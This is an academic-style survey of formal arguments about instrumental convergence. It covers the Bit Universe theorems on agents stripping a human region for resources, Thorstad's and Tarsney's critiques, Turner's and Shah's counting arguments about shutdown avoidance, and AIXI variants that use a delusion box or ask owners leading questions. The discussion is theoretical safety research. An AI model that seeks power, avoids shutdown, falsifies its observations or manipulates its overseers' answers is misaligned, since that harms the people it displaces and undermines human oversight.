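Theorems 1 and 2 hold even if utility isn't a sum over regions. Their proofs compare strategies by the final states of the regions other than $i$, and use only the fact that the state of $i$ doesn't affect utility. Utility can therefore be a product over the other regions, the value of the worst-off one, or any other function of their joint state.

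Theorem 3 needs a small repair when utility is not a sum over regions, because region $i$ then has no utility of its own and its importance may depend on what happens elsewhere. Let $\Delta$ be the most that utility can change when only the state of $i$ changes. For each outcome in the other regions, let $V$ be the utility when $i$ is in the worst possible state for that outcome. Let $u$ now be the highest $V$ the agent can reach without resources from $i$. An abstaining strategy has utility at most $u + \Delta$, and a strategy that takes the lunch has utility at least equal to its $V$. If that $V$ exceeds $u + \Delta$, no abstaining strategy is optimal.

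The theorems require the regions to be physically separate. If burning bits in $h$ could also damage $a$, the agent could no longer swap in a lunch while keeping everything else the same. The theorems also require extra resources to be harmless, which the model guarantees by letting the agent leave them unallocated. They assume that the agent has little or no interest in region $i$, so they can't show how common such agents are. A utility function that assigned a random number to every complete final state would almost certainly depend on every region.

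### Scoring the whole path instead

Theorems 1 and 2 still hold if the utility depends in any way on everything that happens outside region $i$, but not on what happens inside $i$ or on the agent's pool of resources. The swapped strategy in the first proof leaves the entire path outside $i$ unchanged, and the comparison in the second proof works for paths as well as for final states. Theorem 3 also holds if $\Delta$ is the most that events in $i$ can change the utility while everything outside $i$ stays the same.

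Indifference to a region is a much stronger assumption for utilities over paths, however. Someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking and returns it with a full tank leaves the final state no worse, but the neighbour may still object. A utility over paths can penalize taking the car, while a utility over final states can do so only if the taking leaves a trace. In the Bit Universe it always does, because burned bits stay X. In other environments, a designer can use state augmentation to add a permanent record of each intrusion to the state. If the state records the entire history, final-state goals are equivalent to history utilities. An arbitrary utility over histories need not ignore any region, and the three theorems then no longer yield any predictions.

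Adding up the utility of every state along the way, as in Thorstad's description, can also change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent has five steps in the two-region example with weight 0.25 for $h$. It can burn one bit per step in a region, and the energy becomes available one step later.

| Plan | Utility after steps 1 to 5 | Final utility | Sum over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn all of $h$ | 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3, 4 | 4 | 11.5 |
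| Spare $h$ | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 12 |

The agent scores higher by burning $h$ if only the final state counts, but by sparing it if utility is summed over time. With a sixth step, burning $h$ would also give the higher sum, 15.5 against 15. Destroying $h$ brings an early loss and a lasting gain, so it increases the sum only if the agent has enough time to make up the loss. In the original model, the agent decides when to halt and there is no penalty for waiting, so a slow plan is as good as a fast one.

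### Limits of the model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that choosing the best feasible strategy assumes more or less unlimited computation and complete knowledge of how the world works, and that literal maximization is intractable in any realistic environment. For real systems, they therefore claim only that if a perfect maximizer would find some way to strip a region, a sufficiently powerful approximate one very likely would too, if it could work out how. The model doesn't indicate how capable a system has to be for that.

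Although the utility is a sum over regions, the agent generally can't optimize each region separately, because regions share resources, a feature central to the model. If they shared none, ten regions with four bits each would require looking at 81 configurations ten times, instead of $3^{40}$, or about $10^{19}$, joint configurations. The Bit Universe is still easy to optimize because bits in the same region are interchangeable and the agent only has to count them, but the general problem is harder. For example, if improving each region uses up a specific set of tools, and some sets overlap, then choosing the largest number of regions to improve is the set packing problem, which is NP-hard.

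The agent also stands outside its environment. No region contains the agent or its computer, which makes it awkward to study self-preservation, one of Omohundro's main examples. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest crude workarounds. The model could represent death as a state of a region that removes all the agent's effective actions. It could represent computing power by letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it acquires certain resources. Other agents appear only as parts of regions whose behaviour the agent can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that real physics has no boundaries that divide space into independent regions.

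The transition functions are also deterministic and known to the agent, so the agent in the model never has to choose under uncertainty, although the paper's discussion refers to expected utility.

### Thorstad's criticism and a reply

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that such theorems support the fear that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the fear is justified only if many kinds of agents would seek resources to a catastrophic degree. Showing that resources would be useful to them isn't enough. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

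He finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising, because agents that care nothing about humanity will treat it badly, just as he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He objects that the theorems don't show that an agent would be indifferent to people. This objection is correct, and the analysis above supports it, since indifference is the only property of the agent's goal that both proofs use.

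Theorem 3 does cover agents that care about people, but Thorstad reads it as only a familiar point about tradeoffs. Almost everyone sometimes moves resources around for good reasons. A catastrophe requires tradeoffs so extreme that people lose everything, and moral philosophers and decision theorists have developed many ways to block such tradeoffs, such as moral constraints, extra weight for the worst-off, bounded utilities and risk aversion. Designers could also multiply an action's utility by the probability that people would judge it non-catastrophic, or simply give $h$ a large weight.

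These remedies don't all work well in the model. Risk aversion changes nothing, because the model has no risk. Squeezing total utility into a fixed range changes nothing either, because the best strategy remains the best. Capping the utility of a single region can help. If ones in $a$ beyond the second add no utility, the agent with weight 0.25 for $h$ does best by sparing $h$. Concern for the worst-off region also helps. If utility is the smaller of the two regions' counts of ones, stripping $h$ gives 0 and sparing it gives 2, although some plans that burn one or two bits of $h$ do equally well. But no method of combining regional utilities protects a region that the agent ignores completely.

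Giving $h$ a large weight solves less than Thorstad suggests. If the people in $h$ want the pattern 0101 but $U_h$ favors 1111, an agent with a large weight on $h$ still overwrites 0101 with 1111, because the weight only determines how much the agent cares about $U_h$. The designer has to get $U_h$ right as well as its weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion and suggest that designers either give the agent the right incentives for the human region or avoid building powerful maximizers. Designers could, for instance, build satisficers, which accept any good enough plan, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe. Thorstad can answer that the paper doesn't show that getting $U_h$ right is hard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assert that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, but neither claim follows from their theorems.

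Thorstad (2026) discusses the difficulty of specifying goals in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a newer version of his paper that leaves the arguments about Benson-Tilsen and Soares to a longer version. He argues that an advanced system would not need its goals stated as a crude formula. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such systems understand what people want, but much weaker evidence about which goals would guide their actions.

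Tarsney gives the best reply to the complaint that the theorems cover too few agents. His agents face finite decision trees and can have any utilities over final outcomes. His model does not divide the universe into regions or sum utility over them. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. One option gives more *power* than another if the set of lotteries over outcomes it lets the agent achieve contains the other option's set and at least one more lottery. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option. The larger set always contains the best lottery in the smaller set, and for some utility functions it also contains a better one. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost surely chooses the more powerful option,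 because it can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Tarsney considers this only a partial vindication. Most real choices close off some outcomes while opening others, so neither set contains the other. He also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In the Bit Universe, for example, burning a bit in $h$ yields energy but rules out every final state in which that bit is intact. An agent that waits can still burn the bit later, so if time is plentiful, waiting is the more powerful option in Tarsney's sense. Burning looks like a pure gain only if we already know that the agent doesn't care about $h$.

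An agent that waits may still burn bits of $h$ in the end. With two regions of four bits, no initial energy and unlimited time, the agent can reach any final state in which it has flipped no more bits than it has burned. By the author's own count, there are 3834 such states. If the utility function is drawn at random in a way that favors no final state, each of them is equally likely to be the best. In 3549 of them, or 93 percent, the agent has burned at least one bit of $h$. It has burned all four in only 81, or 2 percent, and left $h$ exactly as it was in 50, or 1 percent. An agent with a random goal over final states therefore nearly always takes something from $h$, even without assuming that its utility is a sum over regions or that it is indifferent to $h$, but it rarely strips $h$ completely. This count doesn't rebut Thorstad's remaining objection that designers don't choose goals at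 random.

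## Unrestricted preferences over whole histories and what they predict

A utility function over whole histories can depend on everything that happens, not only on the final state. If any such function is allowed, every possible agent maximizes one. For example, whatever an agent does, it maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the history it actually produces and 0 to every other history. This is the *triviality objection* to any argument that predicts an agent's behaviour from the premise that it maximizes some utility function.

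### The triviality objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, directed the objection at an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". An agent that violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms gives something up for nothing, like the trader who pays a dollar to get back to where she started. Yudkowsky reasoned that if people could spot such mistakes in a highly capable agent, the agent could spot and fix them too, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Readers often also concluded that the agent would gather resources and resist shutdown.

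Shah rejects that last step. Let $\pi$ be any deterministic policy, and score a history of $T$ steps by counting the actions that agree with it:

$$U(a_1 o_1 \dots a_T o_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[a_t=\pi(a_1 o_1\dots a_{t-1}o_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action and $o_t$ the observation at step $t$, and the bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ always scores $T$, and a policy with any chance of deviating from it has a lower expected score. This is the +1 trick from the discussion of Markov rewards, with the full history in place of the current state.

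The construction needs a small repair if the agent can affect how long the run lasts. Suppose $\pi$ ends the run at step 3 and scores 3. An agent that continues at step 3 and agrees with $\pi$ at all the other steps up to step 50 scores 49. The repair is to count nothing after the first deviation. The agent that continues then scores only 2, and $\pi$ is the best policy again.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates Shah's point with a creature that just twitches. The creature isn't trying to achieve anything, but its behaviour maximizes the number of correct twitches. In the reconstruction given by *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts this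 as technically sound but complains that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), concludes that Shah is broadly correct, though he finds the issue more complex than Shah does. (Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used, but not in the main point.)

Once we know what an agent cares about, the axioms still restrict how it should weigh risks. But if it may care about whole histories, its observed choices can hardly show that it has made a mistake. Someone who flies to Lisbon and back ends up at home with less money, and nobody thinks the airline has exploited her. A trader who ends up with the same goods and less money may similarly enjoy trading.

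Coherence can constrain behavior again if we restrict the domain of the utility function. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers a deterministic environment in which only the state at a final time has value. Suppose an agent ends in state X from one starting point when it could have reached Y, and ends in Y from another when it could have reached X. Both choices can be optimal only if X and Y have the same value. To use this result to test an agent for coherence, we have to know what the agent would do from several starting points. We also have to rule out a utility function that values all final states equally, since that makes every policy optimal.

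Yudkowsky replies that a training process that scores agents by the outcomes they achieve will remove any preference for running in circles, so the resulting agents will behave as if they rank outcomes. This argument is reasonable, but it adds a premise about how people train agents, and Shah's point was that some such premise is necessary. Shah agrees that people are likely to build goal-directed agents and denies only that the coherence theorems show this.

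### States, observations and actions

Even if some history utility fits any behaviour, most history utilities might still favour the same kind of behaviour. Alex Turner, who had proved that optimal policies in many Markov decision processes tend to keep options open, extended his results beyond them. The extended theorems apply to any agent that chooses from finite sets of lotteries and maximizes expected utility. What they predict depends heavily on what the utility function is allowed to look at:

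- the state, for instance the last one;
- the *observation history*, which is everything the agent has observed, in order;
- the *action-observation history*, which also includes every action.

Turner's example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels through a webcam for 50 steps. At each step it picks a pixel to flip. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what the webcam shows. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control. Dying leaves one possible observation history, while surviving leaves $(10^4)^{49}=10^{196}$.

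A smaller example with four pixels and three steps shows why these counts matter. Flipping the first pixel leaves one observation history, and flipping the second leaves $4^2=16$. Suppose a utility function gives these 17 histories different values. Turner calls the functions produced by reassigning the same values among the histories, in every possible way, its *permuted variants*. Each history gets the highest value in the same number of variants, so the agent prefers flipping the second pixel in 16 out of 17 variants. If some values are equal, it prefers the second pixel or is indifferent in at least 16 out of 17. In the full example, the share is at least $10^{196}/(10^{196}+1)$. This is true for any starting utility function, so the argument doesn't depend on a particular distribution of values. It only requires giving all reassignments of the same values equal weight.

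The argument also covers partial losses of control. If flipping the first pixel restricted the agent to two pixels from then on, it would leave $2^{49}$, or about $5.6\times10^{14}$, histories. The variants that favour full control would still outnumber the others by more than $10^{181}$ to one. But the argument can fail when outcomes depend on chance. If each policy available after one action leads to three equally likely histories, and each policy available after the other leads to two, no relabelling turns one kind of lottery into the other.

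A chess experiment by Beal and Smith shows the same effect. Their program looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with random numbers, yet deeper searches consistently beat shallower ones. The best of many random numbers is usually higher than the best of a few (for numbers between 0 and 1, the best of thirty averages 0.97 and the best of three averages 0.75), so the deeper program tended to choose moves that gave its pieces more legal moves later on. Positions with many legal moves also tend to be good positions in chess.

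If the utility function can also score actions, the tendency to keep options open disappears. In Turner's example, a dead agent still picks a pixel at every step, although nothing happens. With four pixels, there are $4^{49}$ action-observation histories after flipping the first pixel and the same number after flipping the second. We can pair each history in one group with a history in the other and swap their values. This turns every utility function that favours one of these pixels into one that favours the other, so neither pixel is favoured by a majority of utility functions. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for such utilities will tend to look like random twitching.

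| What the utility function scores (four pixels, 50 steps) | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Share of variants that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state, including whether the agent is dead | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Observation history | 1 | about $3\times10^{29}$ | nearly all |
| Action-observation history | about $3\times10^{29}$ | about $3\times10^{29}$ | 1/2 |

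Turner gives 16/17 for the first row, because four pixels can form 16 pictures. But an agent that has to flip one pixel at every step can reach only half of them at step 50, since the number of flips determines whether the number of black pixels is odd or even. This correction doesn't affect his point that the tendency is much weaker here than for observation histories. If an agent maximizes average reward and stays in its last state forever, only that state's reward matters, and there are far fewer last states than histories.

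The even split in the last row depends on counting the dead agent's useless choices as different histories. If death stops the agent from choosing at all, only one action-observation history follows it, and nearly all variants again favour surviving (this check is the author's own). An agent with arbitrary preferences about its own actions may therefore still avoid shutdown, since it can't carry out its preferred sequence while switched off. But it has no general reason to gain more influence over the world.

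The boundaries between the three domains also depend on the environment. If each observation includes the agent's previous action, a utility function over observations can score actions too. And, as in the previous section, a goal about the final state is as permissive as a utility function over histories if the state records everything the agent did.

### Which goals count as typical

We can learn about real agents by counting variants only if the counted utility functions are in some sense typical, and Ngo doubts that "most utility functions" means anything useful here. His example is an agent that takes many of its actions at random. Such an agent can be very simple, but its random actions will eventually contradict any simple utility function proposed for it, so only an extremely complicated one will fit.

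An agent can have a much shorter description than any utility function that makes its actual run uniquely best. For example, a few lines of code can specify an agent that flips a coin at each of 1000 steps, which has $2^{1000}$ equally likely runs. Fewer than $2^{900}$ utility functions have descriptions shorter than 900 bits, and each makes at most one run uniquely best. The probability that any of them makes the run that occurs uniquely best is therefore below $2^{-100}$.

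One reply is that the utility function could refer to a label on each action, such as "generated at random", and could then be as simple as the agent. Ngo answers that other agents would need other labels, such as one for following a moral rule or one for choosing actions alphabetically. Every way of making decisions would eventually need a label, and he thinks it would be better to study the ways of making decisions directly. Turner expects most reward functions to favour keeping options open, because rewards usually add up over steps and depend on observations, but he shares Ngo's suspicion that this might not hold when utility functions over universe histories are sampled uniformly.

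Others object to uniform sampling because realistic goals are simple to describe. A typical sample from all history utilities is a table of unrelated numbers too large to write down or store. A more realistic measure might give each goal a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of its shortest description.

Shah tried to adapt the counting argument to this measure. Suppose a goal favours dying and has $N$ permuted variants that favour surviving. To describe one of the variants, we can describe the original goal, add $c$ bits for a program that constructs the variants, and add $\log_2 N$ bits to say which variant we mean. The total weight of the variants is then at least about

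$$N\cdot 2^{-(K+c+\log_2 N)}=2^{-c}\cdot 2^{-K}$$

The factor $N$ cancels, so more variants don't help. If $c$ were small, surviving would be at worst slightly less likely than dying. But the program has to contain a model of the environment and a test for suitable variants, which can easily take more than 100 bits, and then the guarantee is worthless. Shah withdrew the argument. Its failure shows only that this method can't settle the question, not that simple goals favour dying.

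Preferring simple goals doesn't rule out twitching either. "Always flip pixel 1" is one of the shortest goals in Turner's example, and it requires the agent to die at the first step. More generally, Turner notes that any goal rewarding a particular action at a particular time is short to describe. He therefore expects a preference for simplicity to change the numbers for action-observation histories but not the overall conclusion.

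Anyone who replies that realistic goals are simple must therefore also assume that the description language makes goals about the world shorter than comparable goals about the agent's movements, and that the process that produces agents favours goals that are short in that language. Both assumptions are most plausible when designers build an agent around an explicit utility function. Shah expects such an agent to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone has written down must be fairly simple. The theorems support neither assumption for an agent whose behaviour merely fits some utility function.

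Turner now considers his result correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because reward functions in training aren't the goals of the trained system and real policies aren't optimal. Ngo had made a similar criticism earlier. Turner disagreed but later called not listening a serious error, and his follow-up work moved away from optimal policies.

### Tarsney's analysis

Tarsney proves only results that hold for every distribution of utilities that expresses ignorance about an agent's goals, which avoids having to choose a particular measure. Such a distribution must meet three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes never changes their probability, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent or uniformly distributed.

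He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. A ranking of situations is *weakly* convergent if, for every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. The ranking is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In the previous section's sense, one situation gives more power than another if its set of available lotteries contains the other's set and more. Ranking situations by power is strictly convergent, and absolutely convergent if the larger set is larger in every direction. In that case, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

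Survival often increases power in this sense. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent can perhaps get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

These results assume that different routes can lead to the same outcome. If outcomes are complete histories, "survived and did nothing" is a different outcome from "died", and neither set of lotteries contains the other. The only comparison left is one like Turner's, which relabels outcomes before comparing the sets. Tarsney shows that this yields weak convergence but not always strict convergence. Suppose one action gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other action offers a choice between the probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). After swapping the labels 1 and 2, the second action offers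 the first action's lottery plus another one. But the agent takes the first action if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the second if it prefers 2 to 1, so the two actions are equally likely.

As mentioned in the previous section, no convergent goal can rank all options. A small example shows why. Suppose there are four outcomes. Option E lets the agent eliminate one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the highest expected utility from each option for two kinds of agent.

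| Agent | Option E | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants to avoid the worst outcome, while a demanding one wants a better chance of the best. A distribution over goals can favor either kind of agent and still treat the four outcomes alike, and distributions that meet all of Tarsney's conditions can come arbitrarily close to either kind of distribution. Predicting which option the agent is more likely to prefer therefore requires information about its goals that the assumption of ignorance leaves out.

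Tarsney therefore concludes that the convergence claim is partly true but may have little predictive value. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected utility maximizer would find such power attractive unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The theorems are much less useful for predicting what an agent will do in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky.

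He leaves open what happens if agents also have preferences about their own actions. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power may refuse it, so no goal would be absolutely convergent. He suspects that weaker forms of convergence would survive, because someone who doesn't know an agent's goals has no reason to think aversion more likely than attraction. His argument holds if the preference about actions is a bonus or penalty added to a utility over outcomes, since the bonuses and penalties balance out and the advantage of having more options remains. In Turner's last case, where every sequence of actions has its own arbitrary score, having more options gives no advantage, and strict convergence fails.

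### What a class of goals implies

If every goal in a class requires some behaviour, adding goals to the class can break that guarantee but never strengthen it. The class of all utility functions over histories guarantees no particular behaviour, because every policy is optimal for some member. Claims about most goals in a class can get stronger or weaker as the class grows. In Turner's example, the prediction that the agent will survive gets stronger when utilities are defined over observation histories instead of last states, and disappears when the histories also include actions. Such a prediction depends on both the class and how its members are counted, and the class doesn't determine how to count them.

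A designer could narrow the class by letting goals refer only to states of the world. That would exclude the twitching creature, but also many goals people want an agent to have, such as not borrowing the neighbour's car without asking. A utility function over histories can express such goals because it can score what happens along the way, but for the same reason it can also reward nothing but twitching.

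## Universal agents with an arbitrary utility function

Knowing that an agent maximizes some utility over histories tells us little about its behaviour. A designer with a particular utility in mind needs to define an agent that pursues it in a world the agent doesn't yet know. The usual starting point is AIXI, a mathematical model Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can simulate, gives simpler environments more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest weighted average reward across all of them.

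### AIXI and its dependence on rewards

At each step AIXI takes an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its beliefs are a weighted mixture of environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ responds to the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$ with the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Bayes' rule then shifts weight toward the environments that predict the percepts well, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards under $\xi$.

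No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior, but other agents can do better in particular environments (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). The value of this guarantee depends on the prior. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some choices of the prior's weights prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, and the usual remedy is to make it explore more.

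AIXI depends on rewards in two ways. First, the reward is part of the percept, so the mixture covers every computable way of assigning rewards, and AIXI learns its task from the rewards it receives. Second, the discounted sum of rewards has a value at every point in a run. If the run stops after five steps, the return is the discounted sum of five rewards. A utility function defined only on infinite histories has no value for a run that stops, and some programs in the mixture stop responding.

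### Earlier replacements for the reward

The first alternatives to reward replaced it with a utility function $u(h)$ that scores the history so far at every step. The agent still maximized a weighted sum of these scores. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes such "utility agents" as having their utility function from the start, so they need no outside reward signal.

A utility function that depends only on observations can still give an agent a reason to falsify them. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to replace its observations. A reward maximizer programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it uses the box once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box's existence,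 and possibly sooner. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. An agent that earns utility for predicting its observations also uses the box, because it can feed itself a predictable sequence. Ring and Orseau give arguments for these claims rather than full proofs.

In their analysis, the exception is the *knowledge-seeking agent*, which Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), designed to explore its world without a teacher. Its utility is

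$$u(h)=-\rho(h)$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with the history $h$. Only the utility a fixed number of steps ahead counts. Suppose there are four deterministic environments with prior probability 1/4 each. An action to which all four respond alike rules out none of them and leaves the utility at −1. An action that separates them into two pairs raises it to −1/2, and one to which each responds differently raises it to −1/4, so the agent prefers the last. It has no lasting use for the delusion box, since the box shows it only what it programmed and rules out nothing about the world behind it.

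Randomness calls for a different formula. If the agent seeks the observations with the highest entropy (the least predictable ones), it can watch a fair coin forever and count one bit per flip, although it learns nothing. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, use expected information gain instead. For a single action $a$ it is

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e \nu(e\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e\mid a)}{\xi(e\mid a)}$$

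where $w_\nu$ is the current weight of environment $\nu$ and $\xi$ is the weighted average of all of them. If every environment predicts a fair coin, each fraction equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the flip is worth nothing. If the agent gives even odds to a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, the first flip is worth one bit and later flips nothing.

A designer who wants something other than knowledge needs a more flexible scheme. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed *value learners*, which can pursue a utility function that nobody has written down yet. The designer supplies a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about which one is right. The agent then scores a history by

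$$\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Because the history also determines the weights $P(U\mid h)$, the agent may be able to raise its score by influencing the evidence. Suppose it can achieve a utility of 0.9 if candidate A is right but only 0.4 if B is, and it asks its owner which is right. A neutral question gets each answer half the time, for an expected score of 0.65. A leading question gets the answer A nine times in ten, and if the evidence rule takes answers at face value, the expected score rises to 0.85. The incentive to ask leading questions disappears if the rule accounts for how the agent obtained the answer, so that no question shifts the weights toward A on average. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when this manipulation is a problem for some types of agents and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

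Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, takes on the delusion box directly. His agent first finds the most probable model $q_0$ of its environment, then computes utility from the states in that model:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. In his example, the environment has three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them comes out wrong with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and gets utility 1 whenever it matches the third. It could overwrite its own observations, but then its guesses about the hidden variable would get worse. By the author's calculation, after 70 steps without real observations it would guess correctly only about 72 percent of the time.

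Hibbard shows this with an example but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations, so it would lose this reason to keep them accurate. The designer must also describe what the agent should care about, and must do so before the agent has a model. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" works only if the learned model contains something that matches it, so the method can't work in a completely unknown environment.

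### Beliefs with missing probability

Wyeth and Hutter also drop the sum in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and let AIXI maximize a utility function over complete histories. They are motivated partly by safety, citing an argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose. This makes it attractive to let users specify the utility function themselves.

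The main difficulty is that some programs in AIXI's mixture respond for a while and then run forever without producing another percept. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI has to keep them. Its beliefs are therefore a *semimeasure*, in which the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the history so far. For a fixed policy, and leaving the actions implicit, the shortfall after a history $h$ is

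$$L_\nu(h)=\nu(h)-\sum_{e}\nu(he)$$

where $he$ is the history $h$ followed by the percept $e$.

An agent that ignores the shortfall in its probabilities can choose badly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which an agent considers two environments equally likely. One action would tell them apart, but either environment stops responding to it nine times in ten. The other action produces the same percept in both environments half the time and nothing otherwise. An entropy-seeking agent that uses the raw probabilities scores the informative action at 0.432 and the useless one at 0.5, so it chooses the useless one and learns nothing. If it first rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the informative action scores 1 and the useless one 0.

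Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the missing probability. Under the *death* interpretation, it is the probability that the history ends at that point. The semimeasure then corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over all finite and infinite histories. The designer assigns utilities to these histories, and the agent maximizes expected utility in the usual von Neumann-Morgenstern sense.

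On the *ignorance* reading, a program that stops predicting gives no information about what comes next. The agent's beliefs then form a *credal set*, the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The missing probability could go to any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

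An agent with a credal set needs a rule for evaluating policies, because each distribution in the set gives its own expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, which for a non-negative utility is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

The integral adds up the probability of reaching each threshold $b$. With ordinary probabilities, the result is the expected utility.

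Suppose the next percept is either good, with utility 10, or bad, with utility 2, and the semimeasure gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Every history has a utility of at least 2, so the thresholds up to 2 contribute $2\times1$. Only the good percept reaches the thresholds between 2 and 10, which contribute $8\times0.5$. The total is 6, the same as if the missing 0.2 belonged to the bad percept, because missing probability counts toward a threshold only if every continuation reaches it. The missing probability therefore takes the utility of the worst continuation, so for these semimeasures the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set. Treating the missing probability as the chance of death gives 5.6 if death has utility 0, and rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives 7.

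Standard AIXI fits both readings if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 at every future step, which has the same value as stopping with the rewards collected so far.

### The perilous environment

The two readings can lead to different behaviour. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses action 1 or 2 at each step, and the reward equals the action's number. Action 2 has a one-half chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always choosing action 1 has value $1/2+1/4+1/8+\dots=1$.

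An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its $t$-th reward with probability $2^{-t}$. On the death reading its value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=\frac23$$

so the safe policy is better.

Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of the risky policy is higher than this but don't calculate it. The following calculation is the author's own. The run stops after exactly $n$ rewards with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. By then the agent has collected $2(1-2^{-n})$. The lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation adds $2^{-n}$, for a total of $2-2^{-n}$. The Choquet value is therefore

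$$\sum_{n=0}^\infty 2^{-(n+1)}\,(2-2^{-n})=2-\frac23=\frac43$$

and the risky policy now beats the safe one. The table adds two variations, also by the author's calculation.

| Possible rewards | Safe policy | Risky policy, death | Risky policy, ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 and 2, plus a 0 that never occurs | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −2 and −1 (3 less than in the first row) | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

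The second row shows a weakness of the ignorance reading. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards reverses the agent's choice, although the environment never gives that reward. The death reading has a different weakness. Subtracting 3 from every reward reverses the agent's choice, because ending the run counts as 0 and now beats every reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied this suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards in 2016. On the ignorance reading, the same subtraction lowers both policies' values by 3 and leaves their order unchanged.

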